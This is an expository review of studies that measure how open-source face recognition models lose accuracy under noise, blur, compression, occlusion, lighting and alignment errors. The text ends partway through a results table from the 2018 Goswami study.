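# Image-level and face-level distortions in open-source face recognition models: what robustness studies have found

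## How face recognition models compare faces, and the two kinds of distortion

Face recognition software compares photographs of faces to establish whether they show the same person. Phones use it to unlock, airports to check travellers against their documents, and police to search mugshots. Current systems use neural networks trained on very large collections of photographs. Many of the best networks are open source, meaning that anyone can download the code and trained weights and test them. These open-source models come close to 100% accuracy on ordinary benchmark photographs. Altering a photograph with noise, blur, compression, grid lines, a band across the eyes or a mask lowers their accuracy by an amount that depends on the alteration. Published studies rank these alterations differently, partly because of the models and partly because of how each study counts errors, and it is easy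 to mistake one cause for the other.

### From photograph to score

*50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (Kim, Jain and Liu, 2025) divides face recognition into two phases. During enrolment, the system computes a compact description of a known person's photograph and stores it. During recognition, it follows the same steps to compute a description of a new photograph, then compares the two descriptions.

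A detector, usually a separate network such as MTCNN or RetinaFace, first finds the face and marks five landmarks: the centres of the eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth. The program then aligns the face by rotating, scaling and cropping the picture so that the landmarks fall at fixed positions in a small square. *DenseFace* (Bultygov, Seliutin and colleagues, 2026) uses a square of 112 by 112 pixels, the usual size for current models.

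Alignment removes variation unrelated to identity, which makes training easier, but models then depend on it. Kim, Ye and colleagues (2025) point out in *SapiensID* that face recognition models perform poorly when alignment fails. This matters for robustness tests because an experimenter can distort the photograph before or after alignment. In *OODFace*, a large benchmark of altered faces, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2024) aligned the clean photographs first and then distorted the crops. The errors they report for open-source models therefore come from the recognition network alone, whereas in a real camera the noise also reaches the detector.

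The recognition network turns the aligned crop into an embedding, a vector of often 512 numbers. The program scales this vector to length 1, so every face becomes a point on a high-dimensional sphere. Training moves photographs of the same person closer together on that sphere and photographs of different people further apart. The network blends all visible features, including scars, expression and age, across the embedding. No single number represents the width of a nose or the shape of a brow, so nobody can read directly from an embedding what a distortion has destroyed.

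To compare two faces, the program multiplies their embeddings number by number and adds up the products:

s(a, b) = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + a₅₁₂b₅₁₂

The score is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings, which equals 1 when they point the same way and is near 0 when they are unrelated. In *Contamination at the Operating Point*, Dai, Taha and colleagues (2026) measured one large network and found that half of all comparisons between different people scored below about 0.001, and 99.9% scored below about 0.15. The system declares a match if the score reaches a threshold.

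Verification means deciding whether two photographs show the same person, as in a passport check. Identification means searching a gallery of enrolled photographs for the person in a new photograph, called the probe. Researchers often report the share of probes whose top-ranked match is correct, but this share depends heavily on the size of the gallery. In their survey, Kim and colleagues added 10,000 strangers to a surveillance gallery of 202 people, and the share fell from 62.0% to 48.4% with the same probes. Identification figures from studies with different galleries are therefore hard to compare, and most of the robustness literature uses verification.

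### The models that recur

Robustness studies repeatedly test seven open-source models. *Unravelling Robustness of Deep Learning based Face Recognition Against Adversarial Attacks* (Goswami, Ratha and colleagues, 2018) describes the first three below, and the other four appear in the surveys and benchmarks already named.

- **VGG-Face** (2015) is a deep convolutional network of conventional design, with 11 convolutional blocks.
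- **OpenFace** is a free reimplementation of FaceNet.
- **LightCNN** (2015) is a much shallower network, with five convolutional layers and "maxout" units, which pass on only the largest of several candidate values.
- **FaceNet** (2015) introduced the triplet loss, a way of training the embedding directly.
- **ArcFace** (2019) trains with a fixed angular margin between people.
- **AdaFace** (2022) varies the margin with the estimated quality of each training photograph, so that unrecognisable pictures do less harm during training.
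- **TransFace** (2023) replaces the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which cuts the crop into patches and relates every patch to every other.

The later models differ from the earlier ones mostly in their training objective. The triplet loss takes three photographs at a time, two of one person and one of somebody else, and adjusts the network until the matching pair lies closer together than the mismatched pair by a set distance. It works, but most random triplets are too easy for the network to learn anything from, and finding hard ones takes effort.

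Margin-based losses avoid the search. They assign every person in the training set a direction on the sphere. If θ is the angle between a photograph's embedding and its person's direction, training without a margin raises s·cos θ, where s is a scaling constant, relative to the same quantity for everyone else in the set. CosFace replaces s·cos θ with s·(cos θ − m), and the closely related ArcFace replaces it with s·cos(θ + m). In both, the margin m means that a photograph's embedding has to lie clearly nearer to its own person's direction than to any other before the loss becomes small.

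Names like "ArcFace" refer to training methods as much as to particular trained models. Kang and colleagues tested two networks trained with the ArcFace loss, and the two differ slightly even on unaltered photographs. When two studies disagree about "ArcFace", they may well have tested different weights.

### Counting errors

A genuine pair is two photographs of the same person, and an impostor pair is two photographs of different people. At a given threshold, the false accept rate (FAR) is the share of impostor pairs that the system accepts as matches, and the genuine accept rate (GAR) is the share of genuine pairs that it accepts. Some papers call FAR the false match rate and GAR the true accept rate, and some report the false non-match rate, which is 1 − GAR.

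Raising the threshold lowers both the genuine accept rate (GAR) and the false accept rate (FAR), so a GAR is hard to interpret without the corresponding FAR. To find the GAR at 1% FAR, a researcher scores all the impostor pairs, sets the threshold at the score that only 1% of them reach, and calculates the share of genuine pairs that reach it. With a million impostor pairs, the threshold is the 10,000th highest impostor score.

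The other common figure is plain accuracy on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a set of 13,233 web photographs of 5,749 people. *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces* (Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues, 2026) describes the protocol, which uses 3,000 genuine and 3,000 impostor pairs, divided into ten parts. For each part, the researcher finds the best threshold and records the share of pairs it classifies correctly. The reported accuracy is the average of the ten results, and guessing would score 50%. "Clean" images here are unaltered but may still have flaws. *Position* (2026), a paper on age-estimation models, describes LFW as a mixture of well-lit studio portraits and low-resolution crops from news footage.

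A small drop in accuracy can mean a large relative increase in mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's accuracy on 6,000 LFW pairs falls from 99.8% on clean images to 98.4% after some distortion. The loss is 1.4 percentage points, but the number of mistakes rises from 12 to 96, eight times as many. If a weaker model falls from 90% to 88.6%, it also loses 1.4 points, but its mistakes rise by only 14%, from 600 to 684.

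Both ways of counting are correct. The absolute loss gives the number of extra failures per hundred comparisons, and the growth in errors shows how much of the model's advantage over a worse one the distortion has removed. But growth divides by the number of clean mistakes, which is so small here that a slight change in it alters the result a lot. If the strong model had made 9 clean mistakes instead of 12, the same 96 mistakes under distortion would have been nearly eleven times as many, rather than eight.

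The choice between accuracy and GAR matters even more. Suppose that genuine scores and impostor scores each follow a bell curve of the same width, and that a distortion pulls the two curves together. The following values come straight from the normal distribution:

| Distance between the centres, in standard deviations | Accuracy on balanced pairs | GAR at 1% FAR |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 97.7% | 95.3% |
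| 3 | 93.3% | 75.0% |
| 2 | 84.1% | 37.2% |

Accuracy drops by about 14 points between the first row and the last, while GAR drops by about 58. The same damage from a distortion will therefore tend to look far worse in a study that reports GAR than in one that reports accuracy.

*Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) lists two methods, ArcFace and MixFairFace, that both score 99.67% on LFW. On IJB-C, a harder collection of photographs and video frames, ArcFace accepts 90.88% of genuine comparisons at a FAR of one in 100,000, while MixFairFace accepts only 73.44%. The gap is due partly to the harder pictures and partly to the stricter threshold. Dai and colleagues collected figures that show the effect of the threshold alone. On IJB-C, a 50-layer network has a GAR of 97.53% at a FAR of one in 1,000 and 94.68% at one in 100,000, so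 the stricter threshold more than doubles the share of genuine comparisons that the same network rejects on the same images.

The LFW protocol also lets the researcher choose a threshold to suit the pairs under test. A distortion that lowered every score by the same amount would therefore not reduce accuracy, provided the threshold was lowered to match. But a phone or passport gate keeps the threshold its manufacturer set, so the same distortion would make it reject real users.

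### How little room clean tests leave

Recent open-source models score almost perfectly on LFW. Dai and colleagues ran a public 100-layer ArcFace model and reproduced its published accuracy of 99.817%, or 11 wrong pairs out of 6,000. The same model scores 98.929% on CFP-FP, which pairs frontal with profile views (75 errors in 7,000 pairs), and 98.467% on AgeDB-30, which pairs photos about 30 years apart (92 errors in 6,000). Borsukiewicz and colleagues call LFW saturated and note that it no longer separates good models very well.

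The models in robustness studies have similar accuracy before any distortion is added. In the clean baseline of Kang and colleagues, FaceNet gets 46 of the 6,000 LFW pairs wrong, ArcFace 30, TransFace 15 and AdaFace 10, so all four are between 99.2% and 99.9% accurate. A gap of five pairs, such as the one between TransFace and AdaFace, is too small to be strong evidence that one model is better.

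The clean scores are probably also a little too high, because training and test sets both come largely from web photographs of celebrities and can include the same people. An earlier audit that Dai and colleagues cite found that 46.93% of the people in LFW also appear in MS1MV2, a widely used training set. In that audit, the overlap affected accuracy by about one percentage point or less. The effect is much larger at strict thresholds. When Dai and colleagues took a different test set and removed everyone who seemed to appear in their model's training data, the share of genuine pairs that the model rejected rose from 1.38% to 19.14% at a FAR of one in a million. Removing the same number of people at random made no such difference.

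In the survey by Kim and colleagues, which includes photographs of naturally poor quality, the best models rank the right person first for about 76% of probes on TinyFace, whose faces average 20 by 16 pixels, and for about 73% on IJB-S, which consists of surveillance video. These are identification scores, so they aren't directly comparable with LFW accuracy, but they cast doubt on whether a near-perfect score on clean images carries over to poor ones.

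### Image-level and face-level distortions

Goswami and colleagues, who introduced the two terms, sorted distortions by the information needed to produce them. An image-level distortion, such as added noise or grid lines, requires only the picture's pixels and dimensions, so it can be applied to a picture of any object. A face-level distortion, such as blacking out the eyes, requires the position of facial features.

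The criterion classifies a distortion by how someone makes it, whatever its effect on the face. A strong enough blur erases the eyes as completely as a black band does, but it is still image-level. Some cases fit neither definition neatly, and this report classifies them as follows.

| Alteration | What it takes to produce it | Name |
|---|---|---|
| Noise, blur, compression, pixelation, grid lines, blobs at random positions | The picture alone | Image-level distortion |
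| A drawn band over the eyes, a covered brow, a drawn beard or mask | The positions of facial features | Face-level distortion |
| A real mask or real sunglasses | A person wearing the object | Face-level in effect |
| Age, expression, pose, makeup, clear glasses | A change in the face itself, real or generated | Appearance variation |

Grid lines and random blobs are the most likely to be mistaken for face-level distortions, since both cover parts of the face. The random occlusion in Kang and colleagues' benchmark consists of ellipses that cover between 5% and 25% of the picture. It is image-level because the ellipses are placed at random, so one may hide an eye and another only a cheek or some background. The benchmark's "facial distortion" is also image-level, despite its name, because it is an elastic warp that would work the same way on a picture of a car.

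Alignment can make a face-level distortion look like an image-level one. Once every crop has the eyes at the same height, a program can cover them by blacking out the same rows in each crop, without detecting the eyes itself. This is still a face-level distortion, because the alignment step has already located the eyes.

Real masks and sunglasses cover the same features on every wearer, because noses and ears hold them in place, so they hide the same regions from the network as a drawn mask would. Grouping real and drawn coverings together is a judgement based on this shared effect. It stretches the original definition somewhat, since no landmarks are computed to place a real object.

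Appearance variations need their own category for a similar reason. Kang and colleagues used generative models to produce older, younger, smiling and turned faces. These models use information about faces, so the 2018 criterion, read literally, would make all of these variations face-level. But an aged face still has its eyes and mouth in view. Training sets also contain many real examples of people at different ages and angles, and few of people with a black bar across the eyes. Merging the two groups would hide a difference that may well affect the results.

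Adversarial perturbations fit none of the four rows. They are small changes that an attacker computes from the workings of a particular network to make it fail, so creating them requires knowledge of the model as well as the picture. This report discusses them only where a study compares them with ordinary distortions.

Glasses are hard to classify under any scheme. The accessories category in Kang and colleagues' benchmark has five levels: clear glasses, a fringe of hair, reflective glasses, clear glasses with a fringe, and reflective glasses with a fringe. Clear lenses leave the eyes visible, so they count as an appearance variation. Reflective lenses hide the eyes much as sunglasses do, and a fringe can hide the brow. An average over the five levels therefore mixes appearance variation with face-level covering.

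## Tests of 2016 and 2017 on VGG-Face and other early networks

In 2016 and 2017, before margin-based losses were common, three papers tested face recognition networks on altered photographs. All three tested VGG-Face. They share a co-author, Hazım Kemal Ekenel of Istanbul Technical University, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected groups would be.

Karahan, Yıldırım and colleagues (2016), in *How Image Degradations Affect Deep CNN-based Face Recognition?*, compared VGG-Face with AlexNet and GoogLeNet, two object-recognition networks that they retrained on about 530,000 photographs of 10,770 people. They tested identification with a gallery of one LFW photograph of each of 4,249 people and 3,143 probes, which were other photographs of people in the gallery. They altered only the probes.

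Grm, Štruc and colleagues (2017), in *Strengths and Weaknesses of Deep Learning Models for Face Recognition*, also tested SqueezeNet, a compact network. They ran verification tests on LFW, altering one photograph in each pair. Mehdipour Ghazi and Ekenel (2016), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Deep Learning Based Representation for Face Recognition*, ran identification tests on five other datasets with VGG-Face and the Lightened CNN, which later papers call LightCNN. Most of their probe images show people who were actually wearing sunglasses or a scarf, turning their heads or sitting under different lighting when photographed. Only their misalignment experiment introduced an artificial error.

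GoogLeNet ranked the right person first for 77.12% of unaltered probes, VGG-Face for 70.13% and AlexNet for 51.76%. These identification scores are lower than LFW verification scores of 98% or 99% because the right gallery photograph has to outscore 4,248 others. A distortion can therefore cause an error if a single stranger scores slightly higher, even when two photographs of the same person still score as similar.

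All three papers altered only one image in each comparison, which resembles matching a poor new photograph to a good enrolled one. Sarıtaş and Ekenel (2024), in *Analyzing the Effect of Combined Degradations on Face Recognition*, later tested both cases and found that combined degradations reduced accuracy more when both photographs were degraded than when one stayed clean. The early results may therefore understate the errors in comparisons between two poor images.

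### Noise and blur

Karahan and colleagues added Gaussian noise, which changes each pixel by a separate random amount drawn from a bell curve. The standard deviation (σ) ranged from 10 to 50 on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255. They also tried salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white. To illustrate the effect of Gaussian noise, they reported the cosine similarity between increasingly noisy copies of one photograph and a clean gallery photograph of the same person.

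| σ of the noise | VGG-Face | AlexNet | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.77 |
| 20 | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| 30 | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.42 |
| 40 | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| 50 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.18 |

The full test showed the same pattern as this one face. At the strongest noise, the networks ranked the right person first for fewer than 6% of probes, although Karahan and colleagues point out that a human can still easily recognise the person. VGG-Face lost accuracy more slowly than the other two networks as the Gaussian noise grew.

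They blurred the images with a Gaussian filter (σ from 1 to 5 pixels) and a median filter (windows of 3 to 9 pixels), which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood. Accuracy fell steeply in all three networks as the blur increased. They suggest that blur removes edges and fine texture that the networks rely on. Grm and colleagues also found that high levels of noise and blur seriously reduced the accuracy of all four of their networks, so the result holds for verification as well as identification.

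Newer networks tolerate much more noise and blur. Sarıtaş and Ekenel tested a 100-layer ArcFace model on LFW, keeping the thresholds they had set on clean images. Blur alone had almost no effect at any setting, and noise alone made almost no difference until σ reached 64, which is above the range tested in 2016.

Some of this improvement probably comes from differences between the tests. Verification is easier than a search among 4,249 people, and the widest blur in the ArcFace test had a σ of 3, compared with 5 in 2016. But a model that is hardly affected by noise with a σ of 32 seems more robust than networks whose similarity scores had roughly halved by a σ of 30.

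Sarıtaş and Ekenel also applied degradations together, in the order a camera might produce them: bad exposure, blur, reduced resolution, noise and JPEG compression. They left out combinations with more than one extreme setting, because these often produced unrecognisable pictures and accuracies near 50%. Blurs that had not lowered accuracy on their own lowered it considerably in combination, and wider blurs lowered it more. A single-distortion test can therefore overstate how well a model would work with a poor camera.

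Nakamura (2025), in the MIT thesis *Transformation Tolerance of Facial Recognition Technology and Informative Evaluation Metrics*, offers a way to reconcile the early and late blur results. Nakamura tested five recent models at many strengths of Gaussian blur and fitted an S-shaped curve to each model's performance. Performance stays nearly flat under light blur, drops quickly over a middle range and then levels off near the bottom. The 2016 tests may have used enough blur to reach the steep part of the curve for VGG-Face, while the 2024 tests stayed on the early flat part for ArcFace. The best models beat humans at low blur, but humans beat every model at high blur, so the human advantage that Karahan and colleagues noticed remains.

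### Compression, colour and contrast

The early evidence on JPEG compression comes only from Grm and colleagues. Karahan and colleagues mention compression as a real-world problem but did not test it, although Carneiro and Vidal (2023) list it among that study's tests in *Quantifying the impact of image degradation on Deep Learning models*.

JPEG saves space by discarding fine detail, and its quality setting controls how much. Grm and colleagues concluded that JPEG compression had a limited effect on verification. At the lowest quality, it reduced verification accuracy about as much as a Gaussian blur with a σ of 5. That was also the strongest blur in the identification study, where the networks were very sensitive to blur. The same compression might therefore do much more harm in a search of a large gallery.

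Later testing has supported the finding for ordinary compression. In the ArcFace test by Sarıtaş and Ekenel, accuracy stayed stable at JPEG qualities from 64 down to 8, then dropped sharply at 4, where the pictures were also hard for people to identify. When compression was combined with the other degradations, accuracy fell steadily as JPEG quality decreased.

To test contrast, Karahan and colleagues multiplied every pixel value by a constant between 0.2 and 2.0, which also changes brightness. The networks performed surprisingly well on darkened pictures, in which people struggled to recognise anyone, but less well on brightened ones. A likely reason is clipping. Doubling the pixel values pushes all those above 127 to the maximum, which can turn bright skin into a featureless white patch. Multiplying by 0.2 squeezes 256 brightness levels into about 52 but keeps them in order, so most of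 the pattern survives.

Grm and colleagues tested contrast and brightness separately and found a similar split. Verification accuracy stayed above 90% when they removed more than 60% of the contrast, but high levels of brightness harmed all four networks. These results support the view that changing contrast is a mild distortion, provided the change doesn't erase detail in the brightest parts of the image.

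Colour changes had even less effect. Karahan and colleagues raised the red, green and blue channels one at a time by 20 to 100 levels, and shifted the overall colour balance by 5% to 30%. Changing the blue channel left VGG-Face almost unaffected. Changing red or green had somewhat more effect, which they attribute to skin colour. Their summary that the networks are robust to colour changes slightly overstates GoogLeNet's robustness. GoogLeNet scored 7 percentage points higher than VGG-Face on clean probes, but the two were level at a 30% shift in colour balance, so GoogLeNet must have lost at least 7 points unless VGG-Face improved.

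Later work supports the general result. Nakamura varied colour as well as blur, and colour made no significant difference to any of the five models. Bhatta, Mery and Bowyer (2024), in *Our Deep CNN Face Matchers Have Developed Achromatopsia*, recommend training on greyscale images, which take up less memory and so leave room for more training data. Achromatopsia is the medical term for partial or total loss of colour vision.

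### Covered eyes, noses and mouths

Karahan and colleagues detected facial landmarks and drew five black shapes over the probe images. The "sunglasses" were an ellipse over the eyes, and the periocular covering was a rectangle over the eyes and eyebrows. Another rectangle covered the nose, a third covered the mouth, and the "scarf" covered everything below the nose. The figures are the shares of probes for which the correct person ranked first.

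| Covered area | VGG-Face | AlexNet | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.13% | 51.76% | 77.12% |
| Mouth | 37.03% | 21.95% | 54.66% |
| Everything below the nose | 41.50% | 20.00% | 52.52% |
| Nose | 20.70% | 20.32% | 35.59% |
| Eyes ("sunglasses") | 25.94% | 11.85% | 31.18% |
| Eyes and eyebrows | 6.33% | 2.97% | 6.80% |

Covering the eyes and eyebrows was by far the most harmful in every network. Each lost more than 90% of its original accuracy, whereas GoogLeNet kept about 70% with the mouth hidden. The order in between varied by network. Hiding the nose lowered VGG-Face's accuracy more than the sunglasses did, while the reverse was true for the other two networks.

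The size of the covered area can't explain all of this. A scarf hides far more of the face than a rectangle over the mouth does, yet VGG-Face did better with the scarf, and the other two networks did only about 2 points worse. Size could still explain part of the gap between the two eye coverings. The rectangle hides the eyebrows but is also a larger black patch than the ellipse, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

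Covering the brow and eyes did roughly as much damage as the strongest noise in the same study, which left accuracy below 6%. All the other coverings did less. Covering part of the face probably did more damage than the weakest noise, however. With a σ of 10, the similarity scores of the sample face barely changed, whereas even covering the mouth lowered the networks' accuracy by 22 to 33 percentage points. Which kind of distortion was worse in 2016 therefore depends on the noise level chosen for the comparison. Goswami and colleagues also had to choose a noise level in 2018, when they compared a band over the eyes with noise and grid lines.

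Mehdipour Ghazi and Ekenel tested real sunglasses and scarves using the AR database, a studio collection in which volunteers posed with and without these objects in two sessions two weeks apart. The gallery held one neutral photograph of each of 110 people from the first session. With probes from that same session, VGG-Face identified 37 people (33.64%) in sunglasses and 95 (86.36%) in a scarf. With probes from the second session, it identified 29.09% and 85.45%. The Lightened CNN identified 5.45% and 12.73% with first-session probes.

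Mehdipour Ghazi and Ekenel report no score for uncovered faces from the second session, so these figures don't show how much each object reduced accuracy. Their gallery was also far smaller than the LFW study's, so the percentages aren't comparable. In both studies, though, VGG-Face lost more accuracy when something covered the eyes than when it covered the lower face.

Real sunglasses are no longer a serious problem for at least some newer models on these photographs. In *Eight Years of Face Recognition Research*, de Freitas Pereira, Schmidli and colleagues (2022) returned to the AR database and set each model's threshold for a FAR of 0.1% on a separate group of people. ArcFace then rejected only about 1% of genuine comparisons under the various coverings. An implementation of FaceNet rejected 29% of those with sunglasses, so the weakness lasted beyond VGG-Face. None of these networks was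 designed for covered faces, and de Freitas Pereira and colleagues attribute much of the progress to larger training sets and the ArcFace loss. Their test used studio photographs of 43 people, with landmarks marked by hand, which is an easier setting than a street camera.

### Lighting, pose and the choice of crop

Mehdipour Ghazi and Ekenel tested the effect of lighting using the Extended Yale B database, which contains faces lit from many directions. With a gallery lit almost from the front, VGG-Face identified every probe lit from 20 to 25 degrees off the camera's axis. Its accuracy fell to 88.38% at 35 to 50 degrees, 46.62% at 60 to 77 degrees and 13.85% at larger angles.

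Mehdipour Ghazi and Ekenel then ran the darkest group of pictures through standard software that evens out lighting and enhances contrast. Accuracy with the same network rose from 13.85% to 73.82%. The dark pictures evidently still contained the information needed to identify these people, but VGG-Face could not use it in that form. The researchers attribute this to the training photographs, which were mostly well-lit pictures of celebrities. By contrast, adjusting brightness cannot recover eyes covered by a black rectangle.

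Accuracy followed a similar pattern as the head turned, falling from about 98% at 22.5 degrees to 88% to 92% at 67.5 degrees and 41% to 44% in full profile. In the 2022 tests on another collection, ArcFace still rejected about 35% of genuine comparisons at 90 degrees.

The Lightened CNN's scores in these experiments are low enough to warrant some caution. It had reached 98.13% in LFW verification, yet it identified only about 26% of people who turned their heads by 22.5 degrees. Mehdipour Ghazi and Ekenel suggest that VGG-Face's more sophisticated architecture transfers better to new photographs. Their cropping of the pictures might also have contributed to the low scores.

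In their last experiment, they widened the crop to include the whole head, with hair, ears and chin, and repeated several tests on VGG-Face. Accuracy rose from 33.64% to 44.55% with sunglasses and from 86.36% to 93.64% with scarves. They think this happened because VGG-Face was trained on pictures of whole heads. They give no such figures for the Lightened CNN, so it is hard to say how much of its failure came from the network and how much from an unsuitable crop.

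### Errors that begin before the embedding

A distortion can make the landmark detector misplace the eyes, and alignment then moves every feature of the face. If the detector places one eye too high by 10% of the distance between the eyes, and the other too low by the same amount, the crop turns by about 11 degrees. If it instead places each eye too far outwards by 10% of that distance, the face comes out about 17% too small.

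Mehdipour Ghazi and Ekenel tested the effect of alignment errors alone. They used photographs of 120 people from the Face Recognition Grand Challenge, taken in a studio, in hallways and outdoors, with eye positions marked by hand. They aligned the gallery images correctly, but before aligning the probe images they added random errors to the eye positions of up to 40% of the distance between the eyes. They did not distort the pixels, so any loss of accuracy came from the wrong position of the face in the crop.

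Both networks tolerated landmark errors of up to about 10% of the distance between the eyes. That is just under 4 pixels in the 112-pixel crops that de Freitas Pereira and colleagues prepared for ArcFace, where the eyes are 36 pixels apart. If later models are equally tolerant, a test that aligns the clean photograph before distorting it misses little of the distortion's effect at mild severities, because a slightly misplaced landmark would not have reduced accuracy. It could miss a lot at high severities, when the detector may misplace landmarks badly or find no face at all.

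Later models are probably not that tolerant. In *Face Shape-Guided Deep Feature Alignment for Face Recognition Robust to Face Misalignment*, Kim, Yun and Ro (2022) cropped LFW faces from the detector's box instead of aligning them by landmarks, and enlarged the box by various amounts. ArcFace scored 99.72% with its proper alignment and 94.72% in their mildest setting, a box 50% wider and taller than the detected one. When they extended each side of the box by a separate random amount, up to one and a half times the box's original width or height, its score fell to 64.09%.

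These disturbances are larger than the 10% errors tested in 2016. Even the mildest setting moves each edge of the box outwards by a quarter of the face's width or height. Both results can therefore be right, but the tolerance found for VGG-Face and the Lightened CNN doesn't extend to every bad crop or every model.

ArcFace scored 79.00% on the original LFW pictures without face detection, which was better than its result on the randomly extended boxes. Kim, Yun and Ro attribute this to the mismatch between the two photographs of a pair. An error common to both photographs matters less than one that puts the faces at different sizes and positions. Comparing a clean passport photograph with a noisy camera image is likely to produce such a mismatch.

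Training also affects how well a network handles poor alignment. A network trained on VGGFace2, a large photo collection, with randomly shifted crops scored 98.98% at the mildest setting and 85.71% with random boxes. Kim, Yun and Ro trained their own network to produce similar embeddings from good and bad crops, and it reached 97.46% with random boxes. Much of the sensitivity to alignment thus comes from training on neatly cropped images.

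Low resolution and poor light are common causes of such failures in practice, according to Kim, Su and colleagues (2024) in *KeyPoint Relative Position Encoding for Face Recognition*. They changed a vision transformer so that it uses the positions of facial landmarks when it relates one patch of the picture to another. The network can then identify which patches lie near an eye or the mouth even if the face is off-centre. This improved recognition on low-quality photographs, but the method needs a detector to find the landmarks.

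Robustness studies often exclude these early errors by design. Carneiro and Vidal tested complete systems, with three face detectors and eight recognition models, but first discarded every clean photograph in which the weakest detector found no face. Karahan and colleagues don't say whether they aligned their probe images before or after adding noise and blur, so some errors they attribute to the recognition networks could have come from alignment.

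## The 2018 study that separated image-level from face-level distortions

Karahan and colleagues tested both noise and covered features in 2016 but reported each alteration separately. In a paper for the 2018 AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, Goswami and four colleagues at IIIT-Delhi and IBM grouped such alterations into image-level and face-level distortions. They tested both kinds on the same photographs with the same networks and reported every result as GAR at 1% FAR. The same five researchers' longer journal version, *Detecting and Mitigating Adversarial Perturbations for Robust Face Recognition* (Goswami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2019), gave the settings of two distortions, added a third photo collection and reported different scores for VGG-Face on undistorted photographs.

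Both papers call the distortions attacks, because someone could alter a photograph to hide their identity or pass as another person. But making them requires no knowledge of the network. The researchers modelled them on changes that occur in practice, such as the lamination on an old passport photograph or a newly grown beard, so the results are also relevant to accidental damage.

### How they made the five distortions

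The two image-level distortions are grid lines and bit noise. To draw a grid, a program picks random points along the top and left edges and joins each to a point on the opposite edge with a black line one pixel wide. Each distorted picture gets between 4 and 10 lines. Because the line width is fixed, the same number of lines hides a larger share of a small picture. Ten lines, five in each direction, cover about 5% of a 200-by-200-pixel picture and about 19% of a 50-by-50-pixel one.

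Bit noise changes the binary digits (bits) that store a pixel's brightness. Each brightness value takes eight bits, of which the first is worth 128, the second 64 and the third 32. The program chooses pixels at random and flips one of these three bits:

Pₖⱼ → Pₖⱼ ⊕ 1

Here Pₖⱼ is the k-th most significant bit of pixel j, and ⊕ 1 flips a bit from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. For example, a brightness of 200 is 11001000 in binary. Flipping its first bit gives 72, flipping the second gives 136, and flipping the third gives 232.

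Goswami and colleagues flipped the most significant bit in 3% of pixels, the second most significant in 5% and the third in 10%. They drew the three sets separately, so the sets overlap and about 17% of all pixels change. The root-mean-square change across the image works out to about 28 brightness levels, the same as for Gaussian noise with a σ of 28. Near that strength, VGG-Face's similarity score for the 2016 sample face had fallen by almost half. The comparison is rough, because bit noise leaves most pixels untouched and shifts a few by half the brightness range. Changes in the least significant bit, which alter a pixel by a single level, had no effect on the networks.

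The three face-level distortions start with DLIB, a free software library that finds facial landmarks. The program then draws a black band across the full width of the picture at eye height:

I(x, y) = 0 for 0 ≤ x ≤ W and yₑ − d/ψ ≤ y ≤ yₑ + d/ψ

I(x, y) is the brightness at the point (x, y), W is the width of the picture, yₑ is the average height of the two eye centres, and d is the distance between them. ψ sets the height of the band. If the eyes are 60 pixels apart and ψ is 4, the band extends 15 pixels above and below the eyes. If ψ is 2, it extends 30 pixels each way and probably hides the eyebrows too.

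Neither paper gives the value of ψ, so nobody can reproduce the band exactly or say how its severity compares with that of the bit noise. The value matters because covering the eyebrows as well as the eyes did far more damage in the 2016 tests than covering the eyes alone.

For one of the other two coverings, the program masks the forehead and brows. For the other, it draws a beard-like shape from the landmarks of the nose, mouth and face outline. Unlike the one-pixel grid lines, all three coverings scale with the face, so they hide about the same features in a small picture as in a large one.

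### The photographs and the matchers

The first collection, the Point and Shoot Challenge (PaSC), contains snapshots from ordinary digital cameras. According to NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, it has 9,376 still images of 293 people, balanced by distance from the camera, type of camera, pose and location. NIST reports that failure rates of four to eight in ten are common for such pictures, compared with about one in 1,000 for well-controlled photographs. Goswami and colleagues used the 4,688 frontal images and compared every image in one half with every image in the other, which gave about 5.5 million scores.

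The second collection, MEDS, consists of police photographs that the FBI released after the subjects had died. *NIST Special Database 32 Multiple Encounter Dataset II (MEDS-II)* (Founds, Orlans and colleagues, 2011) lists 858 frontal photographs, in which the person faces within 15 degrees of the camera. The collection covers 518 people, but about half of them have only one usable photograph and so provide no genuine pairs.

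MEDS has only 2,208 genuine pairs, even including photographs turned by up to 45 degrees, and three people account for 351 of them. The frontal photographs alone provide fewer. One percentage point of GAR on MEDS therefore represents at most about 20 pairs, and many pairs show the same person as other pairs. Gaps of two or three points between distortions on MEDS are weak evidence, but most of the gaps that matter below are much larger.

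The researchers tested OpenFace, VGG-Face, LightCNN and L-CSSE without any further training. L-CSSE is an autoencoder, a network that learns by compressing and reconstructing pictures, with an added penalty based on people's identities. Two of the five researchers, Singh and Vatsa, had helped develop it. VGG-Face was trained on photographs of 2,622 people, and LightCNN on photographs of 99,891. For comparison, the researchers also tested a commercial matcher that does not use deep learning, but they did not name its maker.

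For each distortion, the researchers altered a random half of the images and recomputed all the scores. About a quarter of the pairs therefore had two clean images, half had one clean and one distorted, and a quarter had two distorted. The 2016 and 2017 tests altered one image in every comparison, so the same distortion could produce quite different results under the two methods. The clean pairs usually make the reported loss smaller. If a distortion made a network reject every pair that included an altered image, and the threshold stayed the same, GAR would still be about a quarter of its clean value.

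### Results

The table shows GAR at 1% FAR, in percent. VGG-Face has two clean scores, the first from the 2018 paper and the second from the journal version. All other values in the table are the same in both papers.

| Collection and matcher | Clean | Grid lines | Bit noise | Forehead and brow | Eye band | Beard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEDS: OpenFace | 66.7 | 49.5 | 43.8 | 47.9 | 16.4 | 48.2 |
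| MEDS: VGG-Face | 78.4 or 60.1 | 50.3 | 45.0 | 25.7 | 10.9 | 47.7 |
| MEDS: LightCNN | 89.3 | 80.1 | 71.5 | 62.8 | 26.7 | 70.7 |
| MEDS: L-CSSE | 89.1 | 81.9 | 83.4 | 55.8 | 27.3 | 70.5 |
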